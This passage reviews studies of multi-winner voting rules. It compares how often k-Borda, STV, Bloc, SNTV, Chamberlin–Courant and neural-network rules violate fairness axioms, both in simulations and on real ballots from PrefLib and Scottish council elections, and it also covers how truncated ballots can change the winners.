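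The study also tests a refinement that breaks such ties in favour of the committee that gives the most voters a second approved member, then a third, and so on. Its committees always win under k-approval Chamberlin–Courant too, but its mean violation rate is 6.1 per cent, compared with 19.5 per cent for k-approval Chamberlin–Courant. The conference version of *What Voting Rules Actually Do* acknowledges that the order of names inflated some rates on identical ballots, and leaves random tie-breaking to future work.

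We can therefore infer little from these figures about Chamberlin–Courant with Borda points, which produces fewer ties. Diss, Kamwa and Tlidi (2018) found in *The Chamberlin-Courant Rule and the k-Scoring Rules* that the Borda version elects stable committees more often than SNTV does, but in the 2025 study the k-approval version does worse than SNTV.

### Rules learned by a neural network

Caiata, Armstrong and Larson also trained neural networks to act as voting rules. For each training election, they checked every committee to find the one that broke the fewest axioms. The networks then learned to predict this committee from three tables, which show who wins each head-to-head contest, how many votes they win by, and how often voters put each candidate in each rank.

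The networks had a mean violation rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent for k-Borda and 0.9 per cent for the best possible committees. Most of their advantage over k-Borda came from Gehrlein stability, which they violated in 1.5 per cent of elections. They did worse than k-Borda on Dummett's condition, which they violated in 6.1 per cent. Training networks on only six axioms that together imply the rest raised the mean to 3.8 per cent, and these networks did worse even on those six.

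A list of points is easier to explain to voters than a network. Starting from Borda points, a short automated search found lists with slightly lower violation rates for most committee sizes. For three seats and seven candidates, it found the points 1, 0.77, 0.71, 0.24, 0.16, 0.08 and 0, which had a mean violation rate of 1.8 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for k-Borda. The large drop after third place makes the list a mixture of Borda and Bloc. But the best list changes with the number of seats, so using the best one for each size would give up committee monotonicity.

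### Ballots from real elections

*What Voting Rules Actually Do* takes its real data from PrefLib, an online library of rankings. PrefLib had only 15 suitable sets of complete ballots with five candidates, 19 with six and 22 with seven. The table shows the mean violation rates.

| Rule | 5 candidates | 6 candidates | 7 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Borda | 1.5% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| STV | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
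| Bloc | 3.8% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| SNTV | 5.5% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Neural networks | 8.1% | 11.7% | 10.2% |
| Random committee | 25.5% | 19.2% | 30.3% |

The networks lost their advantage when the ballots no longer came from the models used to train them. They still easily beat random committees, which is the study's basis for saying that they generalise well, but k-Borda, Bloc and STV all did much better. STV did about as well as k-Borda on these ballots, although it had broken more than twice as many axioms in the simulations with seven candidates. There were so few sets of ballots that small differences between the rules mean little.

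A much larger collection comes from Scottish local councils, which have used STV since 2007. It contains 1,070 elections with more than one seat, most with six to nine candidates for three or four seats. *Proportional Representation in Practice* found that every possible committee satisfied PSC in 27 per cent of these elections, and at least half of the possible committees did in 74 per cent.

A rule can therefore pass this test without being proportional. Sequential ranked-choice voting, which Utah uses, fills each seat with a separate single-winner election, so a bare majority can win every seat. Yet it would have violated PSC in only nine of the 1,070 elections. *New fairness criteria for truncated ballots in multi-winner ranked-choice elections* reports that Chamberlin–Courant, which does not guarantee PSC, never violated it with the Hare quota in these data. Large, united minorities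 were rare in these elections, so both results are weak evidence of how the rules would treat one.

The Scottish ballots also show that it is unrealistic to assume complete rankings. Only 13 per cent of voters ranked all the candidates or all but one, while 58 per cent ranked fewer candidates than there were seats and 14 per cent ranked just one. Short ballots can even affect contests between candidates they don't rank. In East Ayrshire in 2012, three seats went to Knapp, Ross and Todd. If 20 people who voted only for Holden, the weakest candidate, had stayed at home, the quota would have fallen by five votes. A few more of Knapp's surplus votes would then have passed to Scott, who would have taken Ross's seat.

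Graham-Squire, Jones and McCune's *New fairness criteria for truncated ballots in multi-winner ranked-choice elections* searched the whole collection for cases like this, in which removing ballots that rank only losers changes the winners. It found such cases in 40 elections under Scottish STV, 19 under Meek STV and 54 under the expanding approvals rule. The search could not try every set of ballots, so the true numbers may be slightly higher. Chamberlin–Courant cannot produce such cases, because ballots that rank only losers never give the winning committee more points than a rival.

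Neither collection tests shortlisting directly. The closest evidence is the Hugo Award nominations that Lackner and Maly analysed. Those voters approved candidates instead of ranking them, so the data cannot be used to compare k-Borda and Chamberlin–Courant with Borda points.
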